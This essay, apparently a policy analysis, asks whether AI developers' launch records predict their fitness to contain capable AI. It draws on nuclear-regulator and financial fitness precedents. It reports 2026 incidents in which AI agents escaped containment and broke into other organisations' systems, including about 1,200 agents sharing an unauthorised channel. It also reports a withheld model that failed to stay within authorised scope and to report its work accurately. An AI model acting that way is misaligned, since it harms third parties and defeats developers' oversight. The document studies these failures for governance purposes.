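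METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot exercise with Google, Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI, which assessed the risk that agents working inside these companies would act against their developers' wishes. The report documented dozens of incidents of agents misbehaving, spread across all the major developers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Google's agents have therefore misbehaved too, but an incident in such a review may be far less serious than a break-in at another company.

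### Pauses and withheld models

The same companies that had containment failures also gave up time and sales for safety. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing for release, and moved staff to security and safety work. On 26 August it wrote that its largest planned training run was still on hold while it gathered evidence that it was safe to proceed. It restarted the run two days later. Perhaps the evidence was nearly complete by then, but outsiders could not judge it.

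OpenAI then released GPT-6 Astra much more cautiously than it had released GPT-5. It started with a limited group of customers on 3 September and later extended access to others, but not to people on the free and cheapest plans (Gulf News, *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*). A gradual release also saves scarce computing capacity, so safety may not have been the only motive.

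The limits on Astra's hacking skills are clearer evidence of restraint, because OpenAI withheld something that many paying customers would have wanted. Astra was the first model that OpenAI rated "Critical" for cybersecurity under its safety framework. The Bulgarian newspaper Стандарт reports in *Най-новият изкуствен интелект прави чудеса. От днес е на пазара* that the public version refuses advanced tasks such as writing working attacks on software flaws, while vetted security specialists will get access with fewer restrictions.

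In late September OpenAI cancelled the release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company said the model was not good enough at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done. This is the best public evidence that OpenAI has kept its May 2025 promise to let bad behaviour block a launch. But OpenAI's own tests had shown the problem, so the cancellation does not show what the company would do if only its testers' instincts were against a release.

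After the incident of 20 September, OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models and resumed only after cutting off their internet access. Competition slowed for a few weeks but continued. GPT-6.2 Astra came out on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation and two days before Anthropic's stock-market debut. In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI advertised prices 20% below those of GPT-6 Astra and claimed to beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on one test at 5% of the cost.

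Anthropic had also shown restraint before the summer. Amodei wrote in October that the company had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up much of a several-month lead. In August it halted external cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, as it announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

On 30 November, Anthropic announced a six-week delay that moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that the company would extend the delay if necessary. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic was also moving more than 100 employees to safety projects, on top of dozens it had already moved, and had fixed more than 18,000 security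 issues in its own systems. The number of fixes suggests both that those systems had many security issues and that the company was working hard to fix them.

Anthropic said that no incident had prompted this delay, whereas OpenAI's pauses mostly followed failures. Acting before something goes wrong is better evidence of fitness, but harder to verify. One reader of StanislavKrym (2026), *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, asked whether Anthropic might have finished one round of pretraining and planned to spend the time on later stages anyway. Another replied that if the announcement were a cover for racing ahead, an employee would probably expose it.

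A sceptical software blogger made the same complaint at greater length in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see when training starts. The products currently earning money arrived on time, including Claude Fable 5.2 ten days before the stock-market listing. But the blogger also found the best evidence that the delay was real: Anthropic had mentioned it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. A company takes a legal risk if it misleads investors in a prospectus.

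Even a real delay of six weeks may not slow a company down much. In November METR found that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). A six-week delay wouldn't stop all progress, but even if it did, a company working at twice its former speed would still achieve almost 1.8 times as much in a year as before. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, welcomed Amodei's essay but thought that making the risk very small would take many years of slower progress.

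METR could make this finding because Anthropic had invited it to examine internal data and interview staff. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions. He also admitted that the company had redacted a lot from the published version, partly for commercial reasons and partly to stop competitors from copying what was speeding up its work.

Both leading developers have also promised to embed outside evaluators with access like an employee's. Mowshowitz called this an excellent commitment, but thought the companies were withholding some of the promised access because they had intellectual property to protect. So far, the companies have shown real restraint in several cases, and each has decided for itself when to end it.

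### Would launch records have ranked the developers correctly?

If an inspector in June 2026 had used launch records to decide which developers needed the most attention, xAI would have come first because of Grok's antisemitic posts and sexualised images, and OpenAI second. Anthropic would have looked better than either, even after its hidden safeguard in Claude Fable 5.

Google and Meta had lapses too. Google delayed the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and in 2024 it had to stop its Gemini chatbot from generating pictures of people after it produced historically absurd ones. When Meta launched its Llama 4 models in 2025, it promoted them with a high public leaderboard score from a version it had not released.

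The table compares these records with what is known about containment. "Unknown" means that public evidence is lacking, and it should not count in a developer's favour.

| Developer | Launch record | Containment failures | Who detected them | Delay before disclosure | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Poor: overruled testers in 2025; GPT-5 reversals | Hugging Face, July; Medicare portal, June; alleged attack in May | Hugging Face saw the intrusion and OpenAI traced it; outside researchers allege the May attack; Medicare unknown | Hugging Face: one day after tracing, eight weeks after the first warning. Medicare: 10 to 40 days after OpenAI knew | Paused training, new escalation rules, limits on Astra, GPT-6.1 Astra withheld |
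| Anthropic | Mixed: hidden safeguard, quickly reversed | Three organisations, from April; another case reported in September | Missed at the time; later disclosed by Anthropic | Up to four months after the first break-in; time since discovery unknown | Halted some tests and training; later delayed its next model |
| Meta | Mixed: misleading Llama 4 leaderboard score | Real systems hacked during testing | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
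| Google | Mixed: late model card; image generator withdrawn | Some incidents in METR's review; severity unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Took part in METR's review |
| xAI | Very poor: repeated failures with Grok | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Whether the launch records ranked the developers correctly depends on which column we check them against. Agents from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all broke into somebody else's systems, so the launch records did not separate the three developers on that measure. Anyone who had trusted Anthropic to avoid such an incident because its launches went better would have been wrong.

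The launch records are a better guide to how developers handled warnings. OpenAI is the only developer known to have seen signs of trouble and carried on, and it had done something similar in 2025. But that incident was the only part of its launch record that pointed to this behaviour. The broken router, message limits and mislabelled charts of the GPT-5 launch in August 2025 had nothing in common with the events of July 2026, so a critic who relied on them would have reached the right conclusion about OpenAI from irrelevant evidence.

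At the time of the GPT-4o update, Mowshowitz and Willison singled out the decision to overrule the testers as OpenAI's worst mistake. They had no later failure to guide them, so the match with 2026 is more impressive than one found in hindsight, when it is easy to pick out the update as the revealing case.

At the GPT-5 launch, OpenAI handled dangerous capabilities much more carefully than its charts and menus, which suggested that its stricter process might be sound. That sign was partly misleading, because the Hugging Face attack happened during tests that were part of that process. But the care was real, since a year later OpenAI restricted Astra and withheld its successor. Neither the optimists nor the pessimists of August 2025 would have predicted both the attack and these restrictions.

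### How much can so few cases show?

A ranking of so few developers can be right by luck. A random guess would put all five developers in the table in the right order one time in 120. But the table has enough information to compare only OpenAI and Anthropic with any confidence, so the chance of getting the order right by luck is close to one in two.

The incidents are also not fully independent. Irregular was involved in Anthropic's misconfigured tests, and Dubach notes that OpenAI has mentioned incidents involving Irregular that were separate from the Hugging Face attack. If one contractor's error contributes to failures at two developers, those failures are weaker evidence of how either developer is run. The contractor's error is only a partial excuse, because developers still have to choose and supervise their contractors. It also excuses Anthropic more than OpenAI, whose agents attacked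 Hugging Face from evaluations that OpenAI ran itself. Other common causes, such as training methods that nobody fully understands, could also explain why similar failures appeared at companies with such different launch records.

Counting agents instead of incidents would overstate the number of failures. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the joint investigation, reports that about 1,200 agents shared the unauthorised channel. They influenced one another, so this was a single containment failure.

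Some developers also disclose much more than others. METR has asked companies to log such incidents systematically and to let independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the findings. Until companies do this, a developer can make its record look better by searching less thoroughly for incidents.

A developer may also have a clean record because its models are too weak to get past its barriers. OpenAI and Anthropic had the most capable models in 2026, which were the most likely to get past an imperfect barrier. Their failures therefore reflect the strength of their models as well as the quality of their management, and a less careful rival may fail in the same way once its models catch up.

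Finally, a developer that tests more will have more failures. Suppose that at two equally careful companies, an agent breaks out in one of every 2,000 test runs. If one company does 10,000 runs, it should expect five breakouts and is almost certain to have at least one, while a company that does 1,000 has a 61% chance of having none. The first company would look much worse, although it was no more careless and was probably learning more about its models. To compare the counts in the table fairly, outsiders would need to know how many runs each developer did and how dangerous those runs were.

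## How do regulators and courts judge whether an operator is fit?

Regulators in older industries often have to judge an operator on a record as incomplete as this one. They can't wait for complete evidence, because in the meantime a plant may stand idle or a dangerous one may keep running. So they have had to decide which past failures count, how much they count, and what an operator can do to make up for them.

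### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, one of the two reactors at the Three Mile Island power station in Pennsylvania lost its cooling water and partly melted. The other reactor, Unit 1, was undamaged and was already shut for refuelling. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) ordered it to stay shut, partly because the accident had raised doubts about the management of the operator, Metropolitan Edison. The company wanted to run the same kind of reactor on the same site, so its failure was much better evidence of how it would run Unit 1 than a bad chatbot launch is of how a company would control AGI.

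The NRC expected to decide in about a year but took nearly six years. *Memorandum and Order* (1985) records more than 155 days of hearings with thirteen parties and sets out the test the commissioners applied. Competence meant having the staff, resources and organisation to run the reactor safely. Character was harder to define. The commissioners wanted "reasonable assurance" that the company would protect the public and obey the NRC's rules. They counted only conduct rationally connected to running a nuclear plant safely, meaning conduct that revealed something about the company's candour, truthfulness, willingness to follow rules or acceptance of responsibility for public safety. They said such acts should generally be considered together, along with anything the company had done to correct them.

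James Asselstine, one of the five commissioners, explained that character mattered so much because the NRC could inspect only a small part of what went on in a plant. It therefore depended on operators to give it accurate information and to follow the rules when no inspector was there. Outside evaluators of AI depend on developers in the same way. METR, for example, had to rely on OpenAI's answers about how it had trained GPT-5.

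Much of the worst evidence concerned honesty:

- Harold Hartman, who had worked as an operator at the damaged reactor, alleged that before the accident staff had manipulated tests for leaking coolant and had falsified or destroyed records, because the results were over the limit. In 1984 Metropolitan Edison pleaded guilty to one criminal count and no contest to six others.
- In 1981, two years after the accident, investigators found that reactor operators had cheated in their licensing examinations. Managers were slow to admit it and slow to discipline those responsible.
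- The company made inaccurate and incomplete statements when it replied to the NRC's list of its violations.
- Richard Parks, an engineer employed by a contractor on the clean-up, complained that managers were bypassing safety procedures. Investigators confirmed this, and the NRC accepted that Parks had suffered for speaking up.

Some of the questions about the company's integrity arose from a lawsuit that its parent, General Public Utilities (GPU), had brought against the reactor's manufacturer over the accident. The trial papers contained so much about GPU's own conduct that the NRC told its staff to read them all. In July 1984 the staff concluded that they would probably have found the operator below standard at the original hearings if they had known about the whole pattern of conduct. They still accepted the company that had since replaced it.

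That company was GPU Nuclear, another subsidiary of the same parent. It took over in 1982. Of the 435 managers, professionals and licensed operators working on Unit 1, 235 had joined the corporate group after the accident and another 100 had come from parts of the group outside Metropolitan Edison. The remaining 23% came from Metropolitan Edison, the old operator. The training department had grown from seven people to 55.

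The NRC added conditions, including that anyone who had helped operate the damaged reactor before the accident needed its approval to hold a responsible post at Unit 1. It made an exception for the operations manager, Michael Ross, whom investigators had cleared, and let one other man keep his job. GPU Nuclear had to keep three outside directors, who formed a safety committee with its own staff and published reports. The company also had to accept two years of independent audits of its training, make surprise checks, and sample examination answers for signs of cheating.

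GPU had also commissioned reviews. Hyman Rickover, the retired admiral who had built the US nuclear navy, examined GPU Nuclear at the request of the parent company's chairman. His report, *Rickover's Assessment of Three Mile Island* (1983), found that GPU Nuclear had the competence and integrity to run the reactor. The NRC gave the company credit for seeking outside opinions, but left the reports' conclusions out of its decision because nobody had tested them in a hearing. The same caution would apply to the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack, where OpenAI chose which week the investigators examined.

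### The vote and the dissent

On 29 May 1985 the NRC's commissioners voted four to one to let Unit 1 at Three Mile Island restart. The majority held that they were judging the present managers, not those of six years earlier. Most important to them, they had seen no persuasive evidence of personal wrongdoing by anyone now in charge. The law also required them to lift the shutdown order once they had resolved the concerns behind it. Voters in three nearby counties had opposed a restart in 1982, and Pennsylvania's governor and both of its senators had asked for more hearings first, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Decision to restart reactor at Three Mile Island is symbolic win* (1985). The majority replied that the NRC had to base its decision on safety and could not simply follow public opinion.

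Asselstine thought his colleagues had missed the pattern by taking each episode separately. Every time new evidence appeared, he wrote, the company moved a few people to other jobs and the NRC treated the matter as closed. The company had usually acted only when a scandal threatened to delay the restart. The trouble had continued under GPU Nuclear. NRC staff said it was the most difficult operator they had dealt with when it came to proving that safety equipment would survive an accident.

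A calculation shows how much his complaint matters. Suppose we start with a 50% estimate that a company is unfit, and each of five episodes is 1.5 times as likely at an unfit company as at a fit one. Any one episode alone raises the estimate to 60%, which the NRC might reasonably tolerate. If the five are independent, together they raise it to 88%.

The majority could answer that the episodes were not independent, because the old management had caused most of them and had since left. Nunzio Palladino, the chairman, added that the NRC had dealt with the flaws one by one only because they had emerged one by one. The best way to decide between these views is to look at what happened after the managers changed, and that evidence is mixed. GPU Nuclear itself was responsible for the treatment of Parks and for some of the breaches of procedure during the clean-up, which suggests that the fault lay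 partly in the organisation. But a licensing board had heard detailed evidence on the new training programme, including from its critics, and found it adequate.

The commissioners also disagreed about what to do when evidence was missing. The NRC's investigators had not finished their inquiry into the falsified leak tests, and the NRC had no access to the evidence a grand jury had heard, so Asselstine did not know how far up the company the blame went. He held that uncertainty against the company and concluded that it had "failed to demonstrate that it is fit" to hold a licence. The majority noted that the federal prosecutor had cleared senior managers, and thought that was enough. Asselstine's approach is safer when a mistake would be catastrophic, but it can keep a good operator shut down over questions nobody can answer.

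Frederick Bernthal voted for the restart, although he wanted more hearings to win back public trust. He pointed out that the same management was running another reactor, at Oyster Creek in New Jersey, and that no commissioner had seriously tried to close it. If the managers lacked integrity, that would have been a problem at both plants. Bernthal thought the doubts about them probably rested more on suspicion than on fact, though the same reasoning could also have supported closing both plants. Similarly, anyone who considers a company unfit to build the next AI model because of its character should explain why it may keep running the current one.

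Unit 1 restarted in October 1985, after court challenges failed, and GPU Nuclear ran it without a serious accident until it was sold in 1999. This record only weakly supports the majority, because even a badly managed reactor with a 1% chance of a serious accident each year would have an 87% chance of running for 14 years without one.

### South Texas

In the South Texas case, the NRC had to judge Houston Lighting & Power, which was building two reactors but had never run one. The company's checks on construction quality were so poor that the NRC fined it $100,000 and ordered it to show why it should be allowed to continue, according to a U.S. House hearing record. In September 1980 the commissioners told a licensing board to examine the company's competence and character early, before it decided on an operating licence, according to an NRC staff memorandum. This case is closer to the situation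 of AI developers than Three Mile Island was, because the board had to judge how a company would operate reactors from how it was building them.

The NRC's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Issuances* (1984) summarises the board's approach in headnotes, which have no legal force of their own. A company must meet separate requirements for competence and character. Character depends partly on how likely the company is to use its technical skill to meet the NRC's safety standards. Evidence of character includes whether the company took responsibility for the project, how hard it tried to stay informed, and how it responded to faults in its construction work, which on this view matters more than the faults themselves.

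The board also distinguished between a company and its staff, since one employee's dishonesty does not prove that the organisation is dishonest. Whether it reflects on the company depends on how senior the person was, how serious and frequent the lapses were and what the company did about them. A false statement to the NRC can be a violation even if the speaker believed it, but the speaker's knowledge and intent affect what the statement implies about the company's character. OpenAI's mislabelled bar charts would probably count little against it on this approach, since they look like an honest mistake.

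In March 1984 the board found no basis "currently" for refusing a licence on grounds of character. According to a later NRC ruling, it still had evidence to hear, including on a study of the original engineering contractor, which the company had commissioned from a consultant. The board also required a report on how quality checks were going under the new contractors. In 1986, six years after the inquiry began, it found that the company had adequate character and competence and authorised the licences. Nobody appealed against either of that year's decisions, according to the NRC's *Memorandum and Order* (1986).

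Both companies eventually passed, so these cases show how an operator can recover from a bad record but not how bad a record has to be before the NRC refuses. In a later case about transferring a reactor's licence, an NRC (1993) board repeated that only a company with the necessary character and competence could receive one.

### Bankers and defendants

Financial regulators ask a similar question about individuals. In Britain, a bank can appoint someone to a senior post only if the regulator is satisfied that the candidate is a "fit and proper" person. Under its handbook, the Financial Conduct Authority considers the candidate's honesty, integrity and reputation; competence and capability; and financial soundness. A criminal conviction does not automatically disqualify a candidate. The regulator considers how serious the offence was, how long ago it happened, how relevant it is to the job,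 how the candidate explains it, and whether there are signs of rehabilitation. It also considers whether the candidate has been candid with regulators in the past.

Doubt about a candidate's fitness counts against them here, as Asselstine thought it should at Three Mile Island. But a bank can usually find another finance director, so the public loses little if a candidate is wrongly rejected. It would lose more if one of the few companies able to build frontier AI were wrongly rejected.

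American courts are much more suspicious of past conduct. Under Rule 404(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, a lawyer may not use someone's earlier wrongs to show that the person has a bad character and therefore acted badly on the occasion in dispute. The fact that a driver has run red lights before can't be used to prove that he ran this one, though it can be used for other purposes, such as showing that he knew his brakes were faulty. The Supreme Court explained in Michelson v. United States (1948) that such evidence is relevant but that juries give it too much weight. People judging a developer could easily give too much weight to a botched launch that millions remember.

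The rule applies only when a court has to establish what somebody did, so it doesn't defeat every track-record argument. Kaymakci asks whether to trust a company with something dangerous, and courts do hear past conduct when trust is the issue. For example, if the owner of a car lends it to a reckless driver who then hurts someone, the victim can sue the owner for negligent entrustment and use the driver's record to show that the owner should have known better.

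Courts also accept evidence of an organisation's "routine practice" under Rule 406, because routines predict behaviour better than general character does. But proving a routine takes many consistent examples. OpenAI's decision to overrule its testers in April 2025 and its failure to act on alerts in the summer of 2026 are too few and too different to prove one.

### What the tests have in common

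Nuclear and financial regulators weigh past failures in much the same way:

| Criterion | A past failure counts for more if | It counts for less if |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | It involved the activity in question, or honesty towards the regulator | It happened in an unrelated part of the business |
| Seriousness | It was harmful or frequent, or senior people were responsible | It was an isolated lapse by junior staff |
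| Recency | The same people and procedures are still in place | The organisation has replaced them |
| Candour | The company knowingly misled others or was slow to admit the fault | It gave a prompt and accurate account |
| Remedy | The fault came back, or the company acted only under pressure | Outsiders have confirmed that the correction works |

Recency is a harder criterion to apply to AI developers than to reactor operators. The commissioners could dismiss much of Metropolitan Edison's conduct because another company with mostly different staff had taken over. AI developers replace their models within months, so a company can truthfully say that last year's failure involved an obsolete model, even though the same people may still decide what to release.

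Candour can also hurt a company on the other criteria, because reporting its failures gives the regulator more evidence against it. Courts reduce a similar problem with Rule 407, which stops victims from using a company's later safety improvements to prove it was negligent, so that companies aren't afraid to make those improvements. Fitness tests can't ignore a company's admissions altogether, but they can treat concealing a fault as worse than the fault itself. The NRC came close to doing this when it gave so much attention to examination cheating and falsified records.

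### The attorneys general and OpenAI

On 5 September 2025, four weeks after the GPT-5 launch, the attorneys general of California and Delaware questioned how OpenAI was run, citing failures of ChatGPT. They have special powers over nonprofits such as OpenAI and had spent months reviewing its plan to restructure its business, according to WHYY's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety*. They wrote to the company that they had "serious concerns" about the chatbot's safety, especially for children and teenagers. They would not approve the plan until safety improved, according to the Financial Times' *OpenAI pressed on safety after deaths of ChatGPT users*.

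The attorneys general of California and Delaware were concerned about deaths, and did not rely on the broken router or the missing menu. They called the recent deaths "unacceptable" (quoted in MLex's *OpenAI warned over safety by California, Delaware AGs*, 2025). One was the suicide of a young Californian after long conversations with the chatbot, which they took as evidence that "whatever safeguards were in place did not work" (quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI reorg at risk as Attorneys General push AI safety*).

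Their case was strong on seriousness and recency. It was also relevant to their decision, because they were reviewing whether the new structure would protect OpenAI's safety mission, which includes the safety of its main product. It was less relevant to whether OpenAI could contain a highly capable system, a question they were not deciding.

Their reasoning about the safeguards was weaker. A death after such conversations is a reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether a better-run company would have prevented it, and OpenAI later disputed in court that it was responsible. After the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC examined what managers had known and done rather than treating the accident itself as proof of bad character. There was similar evidence about OpenAI. It had admitted in May that it released a flattering model despite its testers' unease, but the fuller account from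 its employees did not appear until November.

By then both attorneys general had said, on 28 October, that they would not oppose the restructuring, after OpenAI accepted conditions. The nonprofit's safety committee would keep the power to halt a model's release, its chair would not sit on the board of the new for-profit company, and directors would have to put the mission ahead of shareholders' interests on safety questions. The safety committee is much like the committee of outside directors at GPU Nuclear. In both cases officials used a record of failure as grounds to change how a company was governed, but did not declare it unfit.

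The attorneys general reached their decision less than eight weeks after their letter. They negotiated in private, so nobody could cross-examine OpenAI's managers or see which evidence had reassured the officials. At a public hearing, someone might have asked how OpenAI's promises fitted with the daily-user target that accompanied its "Code Orange" that October.

### Grok in government

The dispute over Grok was about whether the government should buy a product with a bad record. In July 2025, days after Grok praised Hitler on X, the Defense Department announced an agreement with xAI worth up to $200 million. In August, WIRED reported that officials at the General Services Administration, which arranges purchases for federal agencies, had dropped xAI from a planned deal after the antisemitic posts, and that the White House then told them to reinstate the company.

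In August a coalition led by the consumer group Public Citizen asked the White House budget office to keep Grok out of federal agencies, arguing that a chatbot with such a record could not meet the administration's own demand for neutral and truthful AI. In September Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to explain the Pentagon's agreement. She cited Grok's offensive and false answers and the advantage Elon Musk might have gained from his access to government data.

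The GSA went ahead later that month, offering Grok to agencies for 42 cents each, and said the deal would help give the government a wide choice of advanced models. On 12 January 2026, while regulators abroad were investigating Grok's sexualised images, Hegseth announced that the Pentagon would bring Grok into its networks. In their announcements, neither the GSA nor Hegseth explained why xAI's record was acceptable. The coalition repeated its demand in February.

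The objectors had a stronger case on remedy and candour than the attorneys general did. xAI's promised review of Grok's instructions did not prevent the July posts, and the company later ignored warnings about the images and insulted reporters who asked about them. The episodes were weeks or months old, and the company's leadership had not changed.

The weakest part of their case was the relevance of the July posts to federal use. xAI blamed the posts on the code behind the public bot on X, not on the underlying model, so a version for civil servants, with different instructions and no public audience, might never have behaved that way. If the only objection had been that Grok would insult people in official memos, a few weeks of testing could have answered it. But the managers responsible for the public bot would also decide how to change the federal version and what to tell agencies when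 something went wrong, and testing the model can't show how those managers would behave.

The government already had a suitable test. US law requires most federal contractors to be "responsible", which includes having a satisfactory record of performance and integrity, although some defence agreements are exempt. Officials could have applied this test and still bought Grok, perhaps for low-risk work, with a duty to report incidents and a right to cancel. They would then have had to give reasons that others could dispute, as Asselstine disputed the reasons for restarting Unit 1.

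## What oversight would the argument justify?

Conditions in a government contract would bind xAI only when the government is its customer, but Kaymakci wanted rules for every developer. In Bloomberg Government, he called for independent audits, strong protection for whistle-blowers, and a federal AI safety board that could oversee, pause or recall dangerous systems. He based the board on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale, and the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of US regulators that looks for threats to the whole financial system.

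His more ordinary proposals would have Congress require AI companies to guarantee a level of service, warn customers before withdrawing a model, and accept clear liability when a change disrupts businesses, schools or government agencies. The GPT-5 launch supports these proposals without any inference about AGI, since a duty to give notice would have prevented much of the trouble.

Even if OpenAI launched GPT-5 badly, the launch is a reason for outside oversight of AI companies only if other companies have the same weakness and an outside body would catch what they miss. If OpenAI were just unusually careless, its launch would be no reason to audit Anthropic.

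One premise that would fill the gap is that a company is a poor judge of whether going ahead is safe when it profits from doing so, especially if outsiders can't check its judgment. This premise is plausible and applies to every developer, but it has nothing to do with launches. People had also reached much the same conclusion as Kaymakci long before August 2025. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested an international authority that could inspect the most powerful AI projects, require audits and restrict how companies use the results. In November 2024 Amodei said that testing had to become mandatory because nothing ensured that developers followed their own safety plans: "They just said they will" (Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Mandatory Safety Tests Needed for AI Models* (2024)).

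A regulator with few inspectors could still use a bad launch to decide where to send them first. But the break-ins of 2026 involved developers with very different launch records, so every leading developer would need some inspection whatever its record.

Of the three safety proposals, OpenAI's history best supports protection for whistle-blowers, though the evidence comes from other episodes. Employees told reporters about the hurried week of tests before the first GPT-4o launch and the warnings before the flattering update. A written policy may not be enough to protect whistle-blowers. The Future of Life Institute gave Meta's whistle-blowing policy reasonable marks for quality but found that the company undermined it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which stops someone from criticising the company.

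By Kaymakci's own reasoning, the power to recall a system is the weakest of his ideas, because a recall order would come too late to contain the runaway AGI he feared. A board would need the power to stop a company while it was still training a system or using it internally.

### HealthCare.gov

Kaymakci's alternative to self-policing is the federal government, which has had launch failures too. On 1 October 2013 it opened HealthCare.gov, a website where people could compare and buy health insurance. The site had outages and malfunctions that day and for some time afterwards. HHS OIG's *HealthCare.gov*, a case study by the health department's inspector general, covers five years of the project and draws on interviews with 86 current and former officials, staff and contractors.

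The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency in charge of HealthCare.gov, divided the work into 60 contracts with 33 companies, according to the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services. The inspector general blamed the failure mainly on a lack of clear leadership and found that CMS had done little about repeated warnings. HealthCare.gov was therefore a more serious governance failure than GPT-5's broken router or confusing menu, since there is no public evidence that OpenAI ignored warnings about either.

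If one bad launch shows that OpenAI can't be trusted with a dangerous technology, the failed launch of HealthCare.gov shows the same about the US government, which has had nuclear weapons since 1945. A defender of the government would answer that the people who built the website don't guard the warheads. OpenAI can give the same answer, since the people who designed GPT-5's menu didn't test it for biological risks.

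CMS and its contractors also repaired the website within months, and it went on to help millions of people enrol, as HHS OIG reports. An organisation can evidently launch something badly and soon afterwards run it well. (The repair was possible because a broken website stays where it is while people work on it.)

HealthCare.gov is better evidence against having a government build AGI than against having one inspect it. CMS ran the project, and the inspector general did fairly well at reviewing it. Investigators questioned people at every level and published a critical report on their own department. No outsider had comparable access after the GPT-4o update. But the inspector general's report came out years after the launch, and an inspection that late would be useless if a company had lost control of a highly capable system.

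### Two scorecards

Inspectors would also need better evidence about companies than their product launches. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on eight promises about testing, security and public trust, which most of the companies had made in 2023. The researchers turned the promises into 30 yes-or-no indicators and gave a company a point for each one that its own publications showed it had met. OpenAI came first with 25 points, or 83.3%. The average was 53.3%, and Apple came last with 13.3%.

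The study, which put OpenAI at the top of this ranking, appeared in August 2025, the same month that Kaymakci lost faith in the company. The two judgments don't really conflict, because the researchers used only documents published by the end of 2024, before the flattering update and GPT-5, and did not assess how smoothly products launched.

OpenAI's lead was also small. Anthropic had 24 points, and the two scorers initially disagreed on 117 of the 480 scores, so a one-point difference means little. Some points were easy to get. Fourteen companies received full marks for labelling AI-generated pictures and sound, many of them because they made no models that produce either.

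One of the five points OpenAI missed was for empowering its trust and safety teams. To earn it, a company had to show that it had such a team and gave it enough resources or authority, and only Google and Inflection did. Less than four months after the study period, OpenAI released the GPT-4o update despite its testers' unease. The testers were not the trust and safety team, so the criterion is only a loose match, but it is more relevant to what went wrong than OpenAI's total score.

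The companies did worst on protecting model weights, which matters far more for controlling highly capable AI than most of what happens at a launch. Eleven of the 16 scored zero, and the average was 17%. The paper also gives an average of 22.9%, but the individual scores it describes fit the lower figure. A zero means only that a company had published no adequate evidence, and it might guard its weights well but say little about how, to avoid helping thieves. Wang and colleagues recommended that future commitments specify what evidence would be enough and allow the public to verify it.

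The Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, which ranked Anthropic slightly ahead of OpenAI, covers more topics, including how companies respond to safety incidents. Its advice may be more useful than its grades. The institute recommended that OpenAI stop letting its leaders override the company's Safety Advisory Group, and that it assess the risks of using a model internally before using it widely. Axios reported on the index on 7 July, four days before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Although the advice was general and METR had made a similar point a year earlier, it concerned the right part of the company.

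The institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful, that companies rarely disclose what they spend on protecting model weights, and that its method may undervalue safety culture. Only five of the nine companies answered its survey, and xAI, which had answered the previous one, did not. A company can do well on either scorecard by publishing sensible policies, but someone with access to its internal operations has to check whether staff follow them, including when an alert arrives outside working hours.

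### Rules for the whole company

A law on inspections has to specify who is subject to them. Under many proposals, a developer that uses more than a certain amount of computing, often 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, to train a single model must test that model and report the results.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan argued in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a paper for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, that the rules should apply to the developer as a whole. They would cover a company based on a characteristic such as its annual spending on AI research, and would govern how it manages risk in all its work. Financial regulators already supervise banks this way. Of Kaymakci's two models for a board, the FDA mostly approves individual products, while the Financial Stability Oversight Council can put an entire company under stricter supervision.

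The attack on Hugging Face is a strong argument for company-wide rules. OpenAI never intended to release the model that was mainly responsible, so a rule requiring tests only before release would not have covered it. The missing monitors and poor communication among staff were also not problems with a particular model. Company-wide rules would also stay relevant after a company replaced its models.

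The main drawback is that spending is a crude guide to danger. A small company might build or copy a powerful model cheaply, and a large one might spend billions on harmless research. Anthropic (2026) combined the two approaches in its June policy framework. According to Quartz (2026), the framework would cover models above 10²⁵ operations, but only at companies that earn more than $500 million from AI or spend more than $1 billion on AI research. The company's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would also require developers to publish regular reports on their overall risk, so their duties would extend beyond the model that triggered them.

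### What inspectors could find out

The European Union has the nearest thing to Kaymakci's board. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU's AI Act against companies that make general-purpose models. It can demand internal documents, test a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and order a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It can also fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission could use these powers to find skipped tests or weak security even when a launch looked perfect to customers. But the powers mainly cover models that companies put on the European market, so they may not cover a research model that never leaves the laboratory.

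In the United States, California and New York have passed laws requiring large developers to publish safety frameworks and reports on their models. Outsiders can then check whether a company does what it said it would, but only if they can find out what it does. Mowshowitz doubts that anyone can write such a requirement so that a determined company could not game it. He points out that Anthropic wrote one framework to satisfy California's law and kept another as its real policy. An Illinois law, SB 315, will introduce audits from 2028, which could help outsiders learn what companies actually do. But if models keep improving at the pace of 2026, the first audits will examine systems far more capable than those that prompted the law.

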